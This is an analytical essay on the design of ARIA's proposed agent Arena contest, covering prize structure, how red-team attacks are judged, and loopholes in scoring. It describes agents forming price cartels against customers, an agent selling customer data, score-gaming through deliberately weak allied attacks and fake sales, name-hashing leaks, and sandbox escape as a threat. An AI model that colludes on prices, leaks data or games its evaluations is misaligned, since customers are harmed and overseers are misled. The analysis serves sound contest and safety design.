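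ARIA planned to divide a tentative £250,000 a quarter among the active challenges. With five challenges, each would have £50,000. The season's grand prize of £1 million would be 20 times as large, so a small improvement in an entrant's chance of winning it could matter more than their results in any single quarter.

ARIA also planned to take a snapshot of the leaderboard every quarter. If the snapshot decides the prizes, a builder has a reason to submit a new version the day before, leaving red teams no time to study it. The organisers could prevent this by closing entries two weeks before the snapshot, or by counting attacks from the whole quarter.

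### What counts as a weakness

Under the March proposal, a red team's sole goal was to make another agent violate its security policy. Suppose a shop's policy forbids revealing customers' addresses. One attacker obtains a single address, and another persuades the shop to sell £5,000 of stock for £500. Unless the policy also covers discounts, only the first attacker has succeeded, even though many shopkeepers would consider the second attack worse.

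Something similar has already happened. When Andon Labs and Anthropic put an agent in charge of a vending machine at Anthropic's offices, staff goaded it into steep discounts, Observer reports. The later phrase "finding and demonstrating weaknesses" seems broad enough to include such tricks, but it also leaves more for the judge to decide, because a low price can be a weakness, a mistake or a sensible way to attract customers.

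Red teams may also miss misconduct that an agent commits without outside pressure. For example, an agent might sell its customers' data to raise its profit. A red team could expose this by posing as a buyer, but otherwise the organisers would have to find it in their records.

ARIA wants the Arena's software to record transcripts of live sessions, which should settle many disputes. Others will be harder to settle. In one example challenge, agents earn points for finding what their private data have in common but lose points if any agent learns more than that. If one shop's customers are Ana, Ben and Cal, and another's are Ben, Cal and Dee, both shops should learn that they share Ben and Cal, but the first should not learn about Dee.

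A judge could search the transcript for Dee's name, but the search would miss a leak if the name were scrambled. Suppose each shop scrambles its customers' names with the same public formula and sends the results to the other. The first shop can scramble a list of common names, compare them with the ones it received and find Dee's. Cryptographers have methods that avoid this problem, and ARIA hopes that agents will discover such methods for themselves.

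An attacker could also exploit the rule in this example, which, read literally, takes points from both agents if either learns too much. A red-team agent has no task score to protect, so it could announce that Dee is its customer, and the honest agent would lose points for hearing it. Penalising only the agent that failed to protect its own data would solve this.

Physical actions are harder to judge than messages. ARIA suggests a challenge in which a robot must prove cryptographically that it performed an action. A digital signature can show which camera recorded an image, but not whether someone held a photograph in front of the lens, so the judge may need several independent sensors or a person to inspect the robot.

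Under the March request, ARIA would select the challenges and handle overall governance, and its partner would do the technical work. The request did not name anyone to rule on disputed attacks. BT6 would have relevant expertise, but if its members help design the targets, they should not also compete for the red-team prizes.

### Attacking a competitor

ARIA has not published how prize money will vary by rank. If the best business takes most of the money, entrants will have the same reason to sabotage the leader as in the earlier trading examples. Even if the organisers shared the prize in proportion to profit, an entrant competing with four equally profitable businesses would still gain a quarter as much from reducing rivals' combined profit by £1 as from earning another £1 itself.

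Red teams could make this worse, because the March request has no rule against one team entering both a business and an attacker. Suppose a team's business has a 20% chance of winning the £1 million prize, and a successful attack on the leader would raise this to 30%. The attack is then worth £100,000 to the team, before any bounty. If there are five challenges, that is twice the quarterly prize money for each one.

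Assigning red teams to targets at random would stop a team from choosing to attack its strongest competitor. The organisers could also keep each team's attacker away from businesses in the same ranking as its own. Both rules require the organisers to know who is behind each entry. They would also sometimes keep the most capable attacker away from the agent that most needs testing, so the organisers might want separate, unranked sessions in which anyone can attack any agent.

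A business can gain from fake customers as well as from attacks on rivals. Suppose a shop buys a product for £2 and sells it for £10. If its entrant secretly gives people the money to buy 1,000 of them, the shop's reported profit rises by £8,000. If the entrant keeps the shop's takings, it loses only the £2,000 cost of the stock, which is worth spending if it raises the chance of winning the £1 million prize by more than 0.2 percentage points. Real customers make the Arena more realistic than a simulation, but they also let entrants fake sales. The organisers could limit how much each buyer counts towards the score, or recruit some of the customers themselves.

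### Friendly red teams

The March request has no rule for dividing the prize money between builders and red teams. As in the earlier contests between builders and attackers, that division will determine whether a builder can profit by planting a flaw for an allied red team.

An ally can also raise an agent's security score by attacking it badly on purpose. Suppose the organisers measure security as the share of attacks an agent resists, and the agent has resisted 60 out of 100. A friendly red team then makes 100 deliberately weak attacks, which all fail. The agent has resisted 160 out of 200, so its score rises from 60% to 80% even though the agent hasn't changed.

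Averaging the results by red team instead of by attack would reduce the effect. If nine honest teams each fail 60% of the time and the friendly team always fails, the average is 64%. The organisers could also ignore red teams that rarely succeed against anyone, though this would exclude beginners too.

ARIA plans to enter its own red team and ordinary agent as baselines, which could help limit collusion between builders and red teams. Every business would face the same official attacker, so builders could not improve that part of their record by arranging weak attacks. A red team could also show its skill against the official agent, which has no outside builder to collude with. If an agent resists everyone else but repeatedly fails against one unremarkable red team, the organisers have good reason to investigate. They should be careful about treating this as proof of collusion, since the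 red team may have found a clever attack that the others missed.

### Threats to the Arena itself

ARIA expects the contest to attract hostile behaviour and asked bidders to plan for threats including agents escaping their sandbox, fake leaderboard identities, theft of other entrants' strategies or code, and denial of service (floods of traffic that stop a challenge from running).

Some of these threats resemble the work red teams are supposed to do. A red team that talks a shop's agent into revealing its pricing strategy may have earned a reward for a policy violation, but one that copies the same strategy from the Arena's computers has attacked the contest. The organisers could define permitted attacks by their route, for example allowing messages to an agent but nothing that touches another entrant's files. Even then, they would need a rule for a red team that sends a shop so many messages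 that the shop cannot serve customers.

Secrets also lose value when the organisers publish them. In its thesis, ARIA proposed to make the programme's work open by default after 60 days, with delays for dangerous vulnerabilities. It would ask contestants to release their code only after they have finished competing, but transcripts could reveal a strategy sooner. If transcripts are published 60 days after each quarterly snapshot, rivals would have about a month to study the winner before the next snapshot.

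An entrant with a very good strategy might therefore save it for the grand prize, as the Michigan team held back its first-day orders in the supply-chain tournament. With £50,000 available in the quarter, waiting is worthwhile if early publication would lower the entrant's chance of the £1 million by more than five percentage points. ARIA wants others to learn from the Arena, so hiding all transcripts until the end of the season would defeat part of its purpose. Paying more each quarter and less at the end would reduce the reason to wait.

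In its February thesis, ARIA proposed a board of people from universities, industry and civil society to rule on changes to the challenges. The March request described a Safety Oversight Committee that would give independent opinions on rule changes, disclosure of vulnerabilities and challenges that might teach agents dangerous skills. An opinion is weaker than a ruling, although the difference may only reflect an early draft. ARIA also proposed an incident register, a ban on uses that could lead to surveillance, and computing credits for smaller teams.

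ARIA is considering legal protection for the partner that runs the Arena, in case an entrant's attack or malicious code causes harm. It warned that this may not be possible. Red teams will probably want similar assurances before they attack businesses that handle real payments.

### When agents coordinate on a price

ARIA recognises that agents with better cryptographic tools might "collude and cartelise against humans". The March request also listed Vending-Bench Arena, where agents formed cartels, as a related effort, but it contains no rule on price agreements between entrants.

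The omission matters because the programme aims to make agreements between agents easier to enforce. ARIA is interested in abilities such as credible commitment, which lets an agent bind itself to a future action in a way that others can verify. In the earlier $2.15 truce, GPT-5.6 Sol could earn an extra $12.70 on the first day by charging a cent less. If each agent had deposited money with a program that deducted $20 for every day the agent broke the agreement, cheating would have cost Sol more than it gained. The truce would have lasted, and customers would have kept paying the higher price.

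The same method could help two honest strangers trade, since the buyer could commit to pay and the seller to deliver. Technically, the cartel and the honest trade would both be successful coordination, so the score has to include the effects on people outside the agreement to tell them apart. The organisers could compare what customers pay with what they would pay if the shops competed.

They could also add a ban on price-fixing to every agent's policies. A price agreement would then count as a security failure, and a red team could earn a reward by proposing a cartel and waiting for a business to accept. This would be a useful test, provided that the red team did not have to keep the cartel going to earn the reward. But it would reward agents for suspecting every offer to cooperate, including legitimate ones such as sharing a delivery van. The tests would have to include some harmless offers,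 with a penalty for refusing them.

Price-fixing carries more legal risk when the sales are real. UK competition law prohibits businesses from fixing prices with their competitors, and an entrant may struggle to argue that a cartel was only part of a game if members of the public paid its prices.

The programme concentrates on coordination and largely leaves the rest of the industry to make agents more capable and align them with their users' preferences. ARIA believes it can make progress even with "stupid" and "misaligned" agents. This division of research is reasonable, and secure tools would be useful whatever the agents' motives. But it also limits what we could conclude from a high score. Unless a policy forbids it, an agent could make a good profit and protect every secret while using a secure cartel to overcharge its customers.
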